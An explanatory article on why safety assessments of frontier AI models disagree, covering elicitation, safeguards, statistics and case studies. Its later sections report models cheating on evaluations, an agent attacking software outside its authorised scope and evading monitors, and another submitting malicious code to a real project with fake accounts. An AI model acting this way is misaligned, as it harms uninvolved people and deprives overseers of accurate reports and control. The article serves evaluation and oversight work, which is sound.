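# How conflicting safety assessments of AI models are reconciled

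## Who assesses the risk of an AI model, and what does an assessment contain?

General-purpose AI models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write software, answer expert questions in biology and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Some of these abilities could cause serious harm if misused. So before a company releases a new model, and often again afterwards, testers assess how much it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and whether it might act against its operators' wishes. The company does part of this work, and specialist organisations, government institutes and regulators do the rest. They sometimes reach different conclusions about the same model.

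An evaluation is a test or study that measures what a model can do, tends to do, or is prevented from doing. An assessment is a conclusion about risk that an assessor draws from evaluations and other evidence. People in the field often use "evaluation" and "assessment" interchangeably, which makes a disagreement about risk look like a disagreement about a test score.

### The four kinds of assessor

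The developer has the most information about a model and the most access to it. It holds the model at every stage of training, together with the training data, source code and its own monitoring records, and it can run the model with the safety features off. It publishes its results mostly in a "system card", a document released with the model that describes how the company trained and tested it. Many developers also have a safety framework, which sets out in advance which dangerous abilities the company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. The developer also decides whether to release the model, which it wants to sell, and the report found no established mechanism for anyone else to validate that decision beforehand.

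Independent evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, are organisations outside both developer and government. They see what a developer agrees to show them. OpenAI signed agreements with four of them in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what they may have access to: intermediate versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems, and discussions with the engineers responsible. Each has a narrow brief. Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, while METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). An evaluator may therefore know one part of a model very well and have no view on the rest. Evaluators cannot stop a release, so their influence comes from publishing, and how they do this varies. Goodfire, another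 of the four, works primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish what it discovers.

A national institute is a government body that tests AI models, usually without power to regulate. Its particular advantage is access to secret information. The UK institute, AISI, points out in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (written before 2025) that a state body can build national-security knowledge into its tests, and that a detailed account of who might attack whom often depends on such knowledge. An institute mostly relies on the developer's consent for access to the model. It chooses what to publish, and it advises on whether to release the model but does not make the decision.

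Britain and the United States set up the first of these institutes in 2023 and renamed both in 2025. The British one is now the AI Security Institute (AISI), which describes itself as a directorate of the UK's science and technology department. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and then, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, counts 11 jurisdictions with such an institute and lists voluntary American testing arrangements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. It is unclear how much the public will learn from the American tests. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had still not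 released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Regulators enforce the law, so their findings can have legal consequences for a company, which a later section describes. Much of their information comes from documents. Bengio and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act and SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, require developers to share information about risks in some cases. A public authority can also base an assessment on past incidents, which doesn't require test scores. ITPro reports that when California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that in his view showed a "loss of control", including that summer's break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

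### From a test result to a release

Published assessments tend to combine four steps without clearly separating them. The first is a measurement, which records what happened in the test. The second is an inference from that measurement to what the model could do outside the test. The third is a judgement of how likely and how severe harm would be, given who would use the model and what obstacles they would face. The fourth is a decision on release.

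Suppose a developer has built a model called Heron, and testers test it on a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model can attack without hurting anyone. The range imitates a water company's network. Heron starts inside the network without a password and has to take control of the main servers. It succeeds in six runs out of ten.

The measurement itself depends on two choices. The first is elicitation, which means the prompts, tools, computing power and other effort that testers use to draw out a model's full ability. AISI lists the usual methods, including rewording the instructions, giving the model extra training on similar tasks, and adding "scaffolding", software that lets the model use files or the internet and try again after an error. Too little elicitation makes the score too low. Tuning prompts on the same tasks that are later scored can make it too high, so AISI keeps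 the two sets of tasks separate. The second choice is whether to test with safeguards, the refusal training, filters and monitoring that limit harmful use. Testers can leave them on to see what an ordinary user would get from the model, or switch them off to see what someone who defeats them would get. Suppose Heron's testers switched them off, and the developer, an independent evaluator and a national institute all accept the result of six successes in ten attempts. Ten attempts is still a small sample. By a standard formula (the Wilson interval, at 95% confidence), Heron's true success rate on this range could be between 31% and 83%.

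The evaluator, the developer and the institute draw different conclusions from the same six successes. The evaluator reasons that an attacker can try again. If the true success rate is 60% and attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in three attempts is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. The developer and the institute object that nobody was guarding the simulated network. On a live network, the first failed attempt might set off an alarm, which would prevent a second. They conclude only that Heron can take over a network of this sort when no one is watching it.

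One AISI test shows how much room this step leaves for interpretation. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes two OpenAI models that broke into the institute's hardest cyber range with their cyber safeguards disabled. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, according to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Some test conditions helped the models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) mentions the absence of human defenders, a Windows protection that the testers had turned off, and a router error that gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. However, better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human helper might have raised the results, and AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The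 Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber-defence body, wrote that nobody should read the findings as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today. He also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

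AISI and the NCSC do not contradict each other, because AISI was describing how capable the models are and Haigh was describing what an attack would achieve against a defended target. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also distinguishes between a model's capability and its usefulness to an attacker in an explainer on safety evaluations. Inferring usefulness from capability is generally hard. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives some of the reasons: real tasks have fuzzy goals, complex surroundings are hard to reproduce in evaluations, and few evaluations involve representative numbers of human participants. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that scores can also mislead in both directions, because an agent may excel at a test without having the underlying ability, or fail it for an incidental reason.

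In Heron's case, the developer and the institute agreed on the inference but disagree on the judgement of risk, because they have different threat models. A threat model is an account of who could cause which harm with a model, and by what steps. The developer is considering a criminal with a paid account, who runs into the filters and soon loses the account. The institute is considering a foreign intelligence service that steals the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained system, and runs it with no filters at all. The institute may have secret reasons to take that threat seriously that it cannot share with the developer. They may also differ on the baseline. Bengio and colleagues write that some companies count only marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*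 (2025) quotes a developer's framework that tracks a harm only if it is "net new", meaning impossible at that scale or cost with the tools of, for example, 2021. By that standard, Heron adds little risk if criminals can already hire someone to do the same job. This would not reassure an institute that worries about the total number of attacks.

The decision to release a model usually depends on a threshold, a level of capability or risk at which a developer or a law requires extra measures. Developers set thresholds at different steps of the assessment. According to the summary by Bengio and colleagues, xAI bases its thresholds on public benchmark scores, so a measurement leads almost directly to a decision. OpenAI's framework has a "High" level for models that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm and a "Critical" level for those that could introduce unprecedented new ones. Assessors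 must make an inference and a judgement before they can apply either level. The same evidence could therefore put Heron above one company's threshold and below another's. Unlike aviation and nuclear power, few AI frameworks set a numerical limit on acceptable risk, so people who agree on every earlier step can still disagree about the decision.

Heron's developer concludes that the model has not crossed the company's own threshold, which refers to defended networks. It still decides to sell the model only to vetted customers for the first three months, as the institute, which rates the risk higher, had recommended. A regulator might accept all of this reasoning and still object because the company left out a document required by law.

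### Three conclusions that sound alike

If Heron had instead failed all ten runs, the developer could truthfully report that it found no evidence of danger. That would be weak evidence of safety, because a model with a true success rate of 26% would still fail ten times in a row about one time in twenty, and poor elicitation could hide a far higher rate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the worst behaviour that testers find as only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. For example, in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39% of the challenges in the "Hard" class and none in the "Elite" class above it. Irregular did not see the model solve an Elite challenge under its test conditions, but a better-equipped team might.

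"Danger cannot be ruled out" is a statement about the limits of the evidence. An assessor may reach this conclusion because some results look worrying, or because the model does so well on the available tests that they can no longer distinguish harmless ability from harmful ability. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies in 2025 could not rule out, from their tests, that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies released the models with additional safeguards as a precaution, without having shown that the models were dangerous.

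After ten failures on the water-company range, both statements about Heron would be true. If the developer publishes one and the institute publishes the other, news outlets will report a conflict even though there may not be one.

Neither is enough to show that a system is safe. That takes a positive argument, usually a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to operate in a particular context. For Heron, the top claim might be that selling access over the internet will not noticeably increase successful attacks on companies. Narrower claims would support it, for instance that the filters stop nearly all attack requests, that the company detects and removes users who get round them, and that no one can steal the weights. Each claim needs its own evidence, and if the one about theft fails, the whole argument fails, however good the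 filters are. A safety case can succeed even for a very capable model, because the developer can rely on the safeguards without disputing the six successes out of ten. It applies only to its own context, so a case for supervised online access does not cover publishing the weights. In its early lessons, AISI thought the science was too young for outside tests to certify a system as safe. An institute that reports no serious findings has therefore not endorsed the developer's safety case, even if the press release implies that it has.

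Some questions in such an argument are much easier to settle than others. A routine question has an agreed test, a known margin of error and an agreed reading of the result. Whether Heron beats its predecessor on the water-company range could be a routine question, given enough runs. A question is uncertain when the test, its meaning or the threat model is in dispute, so answering it requires expert judgement. Whether Heron would help a criminal gang cut off a city's water is clearly an uncertain question.

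## Why do two tests of the same model give different results?

In 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, on "The Last Ones", a cyber range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports 6 successes in 10 runs from a later round of tests on the same range. The difference could come from the model, the test or chance, and chance is the quickest to check.

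### Chance

If nothing had changed between the two rounds, the nine successes would have fallen at random among the twenty runs. In 62,120 of the 167,960 ways to place them, the two rounds differ by three successes or more, so luck alone would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. This is the two-sided p-value of Fisher's exact test, and by convention researchers start to take a difference seriously when the p-value is below 5%. With the same success rates, 20 runs in each round would give a p-value of about 11%, and 30 runs about 4%.

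So the twenty runs are too few to show whether the model had improved, but AISI had some further evidence that it had. In the later round the model also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 runs, which it had failed to do before. More runs would help, but they are expensive because AISI allows each one up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Assessors should at least publish the number of runs along with the success rate, because "60%" could mean six runs out of ten or six hundred out of a thousand.

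### Different versions of the model

AISI tested two versions of the model under the same name. The later round used a newer checkpoint (a later saved state of the model), and AISI attributes the stronger results to that checkpoint.

The same confusion lay behind a public argument about Mythos Preview. Some people said that it was no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and that Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and found that the sceptics weren't necessarily wrong, because some published scores came from an early version that was close to GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), compared with about three months for GPT-5.5 (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, so the size of the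 lead is uncertain. Many of the benchmarks that people first used for the comparison could hardly have shown a lead, because both models scored close to the maximum.

Two tests of the same model can give different results because the assessors tested different versions of it. A later version usually scores higher, though extra refusal training could lower its score on dangerous tasks. To tell whether this explains a difference, readers need to know exactly which checkpoint each assessor tested and whether customers get the same one.

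### Safeguards on or off

Safeguards lower a model's score on dangerous tasks, so an assessor has to disclose which ones were active. Reporting that they were "off" is too vague, because a developer can switch off an external filter while the model's refusal training remains, and the remaining refusals make the model look less capable than it is. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, found that Meta had tested models "without guardrails" that still refused requests, and that Anthropic had used a "low-refusal" version without saying how often it refused.

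Newer documents can also be unclear about test conditions. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and Astra did so 0% of the time. The sentence reporting these results doesn't specify whether Astra also ran without safeguards. If Astra ran with them, the two results differ in both the model and the test conditions.

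Bowen and colleagues argue that companies should report results both with and without safeguards. They illustrated this with four models that are now old. Because they had no access to versions without safeguards, they estimated the models' underlying knowledge from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which were innocuous enough that the models almost never refused. They then turned these into open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a safety classifier rated as unsafe, and measured how often each model complied. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the unsafe requests and o1 with only 10–15%. Reporting only knowledge would have made these two models look equally dangerous. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as rarely as o1 but answered only 45% of the questions correctly, a difference that reporting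 only refusals would have hidden.

The two results together can also help a developer decide what to do. If a model has dangerous abilities but refuses reliably, the priority is to stop people from stealing the weights or training the refusals away. If it has no dangerous abilities and refuses poorly, it may be safe to release, but its safeguards aren't ready for a more capable successor.

One objection to reporting results both with and without safeguards is that a safety case needs only one sound argument. If a developer can show that its model lacks the dangerous ability, it doesn't also need to show that the safeguards work, and vice versa. Bowen and colleagues reply that evaluations should also help people plan for future models and for the failure of safeguards. Disputes between assessors provide a simpler reason to report both. If Heron's developer published only a refusal rate, and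 the institute published only its six successes with safeguards off, nobody could tell whether they disagreed.

Critics also object that poor elicitation can hide a model's abilities even with its safeguards off. Bowen and colleagues suggest leaving a safety margin for this, and they concede that their proposal mainly addresses misuse and does little about models that deceive their operators.

The practical objection is harder to answer. Developers may train a model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time, so a version without safeguards might not exist until someone builds it, and it would be very useful to anyone who stole it. Permissive test conditions are also risky. In July 2026, agents in one AISI cyber evaluation took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Bowen and colleagues propose strict access controls, and would let companies give sensitive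 results confidentially to a national institute, which would publish a summary. That seems a reasonable compromise for the most capable models, although outsiders would have to trust the summary. The second draft of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also called for a comparison with and without mitigations.

### Elicitation

Two assessors can test the same checkpoint with the same safeguards and still get very different performance from it. One example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, where the score depends on how few actions a player needs. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, connects models to the games through software called a harness, which controls what a model sees and remembers.

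In July 2026 OpenAI objected to the standard version of this software, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again. The software also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed two settings so that GPT-5.6 Sol kept its reasoning and summarised long histories. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

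ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the next model, GPT-6 Astra, a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter" harness, which uses OpenAI's own memory features. Astra reached these scores at different levels of reasoning effort. At "high" effort with both harnesses, the gap is larger, 54.8% against 99.9%. With effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter.

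Both figures are valid, but they measure different things. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. The Provider Adapter result usually matters more for a risk assessment, because a determined attacker will use whatever works. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that the EU's Code of Practice similarly requires elicitation that matches the abilities of likely misusers and the expected use of the model. A comparison between models should use the same harness for both. Astra's 99.9% from the Provider Adapter nevertheless spread widely alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that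 the outlet had published this comparison itself.

The computing budget can matter as much as the software. No model AISI tested could finish The Last Ones with a budget under 30 million tokens, and AISI explains that a fixed budget runs out on the longest tasks first. A failure may therefore mean only that the run was too short. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59% when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. The effect is smaller on AISI's shorter cyber tasks. According to The Decoder, models solved about 8% of these only with more than 10 million tokens.

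A low token budget therefore lowers scores, especially for recent models, which make the best use of extra tokens. AISI still sets a cap of 2.5 million tokens when it measures trends in cyber ability. Without the cap, the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a trend, and keeping the cap constant makes models from different years comparable. The cap is sensible for tracking progress, but it would be a poor way to decide how dangerous a new model is.

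Readers can detect differences in elicitation only if the assessor publishes the harness, the reasoning effort, the token budget and the tools. Internet access is easy to overlook. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recounts that CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation didn't clearly specify either setting, so CAISI learned of the difference from transcripts the others had posted. National institutes that test a model jointly have to agree on such settings beforehand.

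### Attempts, grading and human comparisons

Assessors can also turn identical runs into different scores. Many benchmarks report pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts, but assessors choose different values of k. According to Epoch AI's list of cyber benchmarks, AISI reports the average success of a single attempt (pass@1), Anthropic used pass@8 for a test on financial software, and OpenAI has used pass@12 for hacking puzzles and pass@16 for its own cyber ranges.

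Suppose Heron has a 10% chance of solving a puzzle on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Its expected score is 10% with one attempt (pass@1), 57% with eight (pass@8) and 81% with sixteen (pass@16). Which figure is relevant depends on whether an attacker could retry unnoticed, and Heron's assessors disagreed about that. Readers can convert one figure into another if the report gives the number of attempts and, preferably, the result of each.

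Grading rules can raise or lower a score. In its first ten runs on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps. An assessor who gives partial credit would report 69%, while one who counts only complete attacks would report 30%. The definition of success also affects the score. CyberGym, a benchmark of known software flaws, requires a model to crash a program using a particular flaw, and counts the crash only if it no longer happens once that flaw is fixed. Causing any crash at all is much easier, and Anthropic reported that frontier models do so more than 95% of the time.

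Broken or impossible tasks lower scores. ExploitGym tests whether models can take control of software through known flaws, and its creators estimated that only 60–70% of its tasks were solvable in the default setting. Epoch AI therefore treats 65% as the maximum score. If that is right, a model with a raw score of 50% solved about 77% of the solvable tasks. To compare two scores, readers need the marking rules, the number of tasks left out, and an estimate of how many of the remaining tasks are solvable.

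Many results also depend on human comparison data, which are often sparse. AISI describes cyber ability partly by how long a human expert would need for the tasks a model can complete. It timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or longer, and AISI has few human timings for those. If the experts were slow or the estimates too high, the model will seem more capable than it is.

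GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 38.3% on ARC-AGI-3 can look poor or respectable, depending on which human figure it is compared with. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, while OpenAI estimates from the official records of human play that the average tester scored 48%. ARC Prize's measure of efficiency uses the median number of actions among people who completed a level, which leaves out those who gave up. That probably makes it a harder standard than a median of everyone who tried. Assessors should say who the human participants were, how many there were, what tools they had, and how the results of people who failed were handled.

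### Cheating

A model may also get a correct answer in a way that its testers didn't intend. It might, for instance, find the solution on the internet or break into the software that marks the test. The score is too high if nobody notices, and testers who do notice have to decide how to score the attempt.

AISI studied how often models cheat in its cyber tests, where a model has to find a hidden string of characters, called a flag, by hacking a simulated system. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. A language model acting as a monitor read the record of each run and marked violations. AISI refined the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then checked it against examples of cheating that people had found by hand.

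All five models attempted to cheat in some of their runs. TNW's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* puts the number of runs at 475 for each model, and The Decoder lists the rates:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

If the runs were independent, the gap between the highest and lowest rates would be unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.002). The gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol could easily be noise (p ≈ 0.5). AISI treats all the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. AISI also lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which may have made their cheating harder to spot. Asking the models afterwards could not replace the monitor, because they described their cheating as wrong less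 than half the time.

These are rates of attempted cheating, so they don't mean that AISI's published scores are inflated by 8–14%. AISI checks transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated its way past this check, though its records would not include any successful cheating it failed to detect.

CAISI's rates are much lower, but they don't show that models cheat less in American tests, because CAISI measured cheating differently. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* reports rates between 0.1% and 4.8% of runs, depending on the benchmark and the type of cheating. CAISI counted only successful solutions. It also used a different definition, under which a model cheats if it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the task works in practice, even if it breaks no stated rule. The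 detection methods differ as well. According to CAISI's description, it averages the confidence of several reviewer models on a scale of 1 to 10 and reports cases that score 5 or more, so a stricter cut-off would have produced lower rates.

The effect on a headline result can be very large. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would need, that the model completes successfully half the time. It doesn't mean that the model can work for that long without a break (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had previously tested with the same kind of harness. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests, and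 in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

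Each rule for scoring cheating assumes something about how the model would have done without cheating. Suppose Heron tries ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, which is the usual rule, and 70% if it counts as success. The 30% figure understates Heron's ability if it could have solved some of those four tasks honestly, while the 70% figure overstates it if it could not. Leaving the four tasks out gives 50%, which is fair only if they were about as hard for Heron as the other six.

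In METR's test that last condition was doubtful. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, so the middle estimate's interval runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work. The tasks take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, so the two higher estimates also depend on extrapolating a trend far beyond any task the model attempted. METR considers 270 hours well outside the range that its tasks can measure reliably. Even the lowest estimate depends on the choice of rule and on how much cheating METR detected, and METR regards none of the three as a robust measurement.

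A different evaluator might have seen less cheating from the same model. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, and CAISI found that some of its own instructions were ambiguous or too broad. An assessor should therefore publish the rules it gave the model, its definition of cheating, how it looked for violations, how many it found, and the score under each reasonable way of treating them. METR published all three estimates, so a reader who prefers a different treatment can see how it changes the score.

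METR still reached a conclusion about risk, judging that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research, an ability that would have placed it at OpenAI's "Critical" level for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. METR also disclosed that OpenAI had to approve the post before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

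## Where have developers and outside assessors reached different conclusions?

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within the limits of its task. Later that month AISI reported that Astra attacked software outside those limits more than four times as often as Sol. Both sets of measurements may be correct, even though the two reports seem to contradict each other.

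Two conclusions contradict each other only if they can't both be true once each is stated in full, with the model version, the tasks, the safeguards and the rate. If both could be true, the assessors answered different questions. Otherwise, at least one assessor is wrong, and it should be possible to name an observation that would show which.

Suppose Heron's developer says that the model obeys its instructions, and the institute says that it ignores them. The developer may mean that Heron broke a rule in 1% of customers' ordinary tasks. The institute may mean that, with the filters off, Heron broke a rule in 30% of its attempts to enter a simulated network. Both findings can be true. But if the developer had claimed that Heron breaks rules no more than 1% of the time on any task, the institute's result would be a counterexample. Writing the conclusions out therefore also shows when a claim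 is broader than its evidence.

### GPT-6 Astra

AISI tested whether models given a security task would attack unrelated software. It tested Astra before the public release, in a simulation that touched no live systems, and switched off the cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block such activity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. AISI then tightened the instructions to allow attacks only on listed local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

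Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking is arguably an improvement, since a person could have refused, but AISI's test can't show whether Astra would have accepted a refusal.

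OpenAI asked a broader question, about Astra's alignment. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including whether it respects the limits it is given. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) bases its answer on a new set of alignment evaluations and a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, the company's coding agent. In that simulation, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol.

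A model can be safer than another on average but much more dangerous on a rare kind of task. Suppose, to use invented figures, that one task in a thousand resembles AISI's scenarios, and that on all other tasks Sol misbehaves 2% of the time and Astra 1%. If the models misbehave at AISI's rates on the rare tasks, Sol's overall rate would be 2.00% and Astra's 1.03%. Astra would still look about twice as safe, because the tasks on which it is more dangerous are too rare to change the average much.

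OpenAI's simulation and AISI's test are therefore compatible. OpenAI's conclusion is harder to defend, because the company describes Astra without qualification as "stronger at respecting safety and security boundaries and staying within its authorized scope". If that claim covers every kind of task, it conflicts with AISI's result. AISI's result also conflicts, more narrowly, with the OpenAI test described earlier, in which Sol often went beyond its authorised target and Astra never did. That test is much closer to AISI's question, but it ranks the two models in the opposite order. The scenarios differed, and the safeguards may have differed too. Running both models on both sets of scenarios, with identical safeguards, would show whether either ranking holds up.

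AISI's figures have weaknesses too. A completed attack requires skill as well as willingness, so a less capable model might try just as often and score lower. AISI considers the main limitation to be that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result. This could bias the result in either direction, because a model that thinks nobody can get hurt may attack more freely, while one that suspects its conduct is being tested may hold back.

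AISI notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour, so the 29.2% also doesn't measure how often Astra would attack someone in normal use. OpenAI also monitors for misalignment whenever outside users run Astra with tools. However, it reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when told to carry out sabotage. It also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it acts. AISI similarly warns that monitoring may become less reliable as models improve. This shared concern about monitoring is probably the most worrying finding in either account.

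OpenAI published its overview on 3 September, more than three weeks before AISI's result, so the overview was not a reply. Help Net Security's article on the result includes no comment from OpenAI. On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) noted in the model's system card that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations and added Astra's scores on the new versions. It did not attribute the change to AISI.

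Irregular, an outside evaluator, was less alarmed by Astra's hacking ability than the model's developer, OpenAI. OpenAI had rated the model "Critical" because, with the right tools and access, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. Irregular agreed that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two statements are compatible because a system can be well protected without being fully hardened, but Irregular's result gave sceptics some reason to doubt the rating.

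Astra later succeeded on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, which supports OpenAI's conclusion, although nobody was defending the network. Help Net Security reports that AISI had not planted a way in and that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

### The July incident in AISI's cyber tests

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes AISI's July 2026 evaluation, in which agents acted against real people. It attributes 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, after failing to solve its challenge by permitted means, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project run by a developer with no connection to the test, then used fake accounts to press for approval. When an outside developer warned that the code was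 malicious, the model continued until it ran out of tokens. Nobody approved the code, and AISI found no real-world harm.

AISI and Anthropic each investigated why this happened and published their analyses on the same day in October. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* calls them a joint review, but the two teams worked separately, though they shared transcripts and discussed their findings. Their agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than it would have been if they had had no contact. Each organisation also had a reason to emphasise the other's part in the incident. Anthropic had trained the model, while AISI had deliberately given it internet access and, in some challenges, had mistakenly put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in 7 of its 10 runs with such instructions.

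*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's investigation into whether Mythos 5 behaved as it did because it mistakenly believed its human targets were simulated. The model had described them that way during the attack. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its full history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added evidence that the developer was a real person outside the test. They then either let the model continue, with another program simulating the outside world, or asked it directly about the target.

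With about four such insertions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With sixteen, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs, which puts the true rate between 4% and 30%. A mistaken belief therefore can't fully explain the attacks, because the model still attacked under conditions where it gave the correct answer when asked. Järviniemi and colleagues favour "motivated reasoning" as an explanation, meaning that the model reached whatever conclusion let it carry on. In one common example, it inferred from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant that the developer was an AI, although many human developers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid arguments the team found supported the view that the target was simulated.

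The team acknowledges that the experiment is partly artificial. Developers would normally state a task's limits in the model's instructions, and a model may give less weight to a warning in a summary of its own work.

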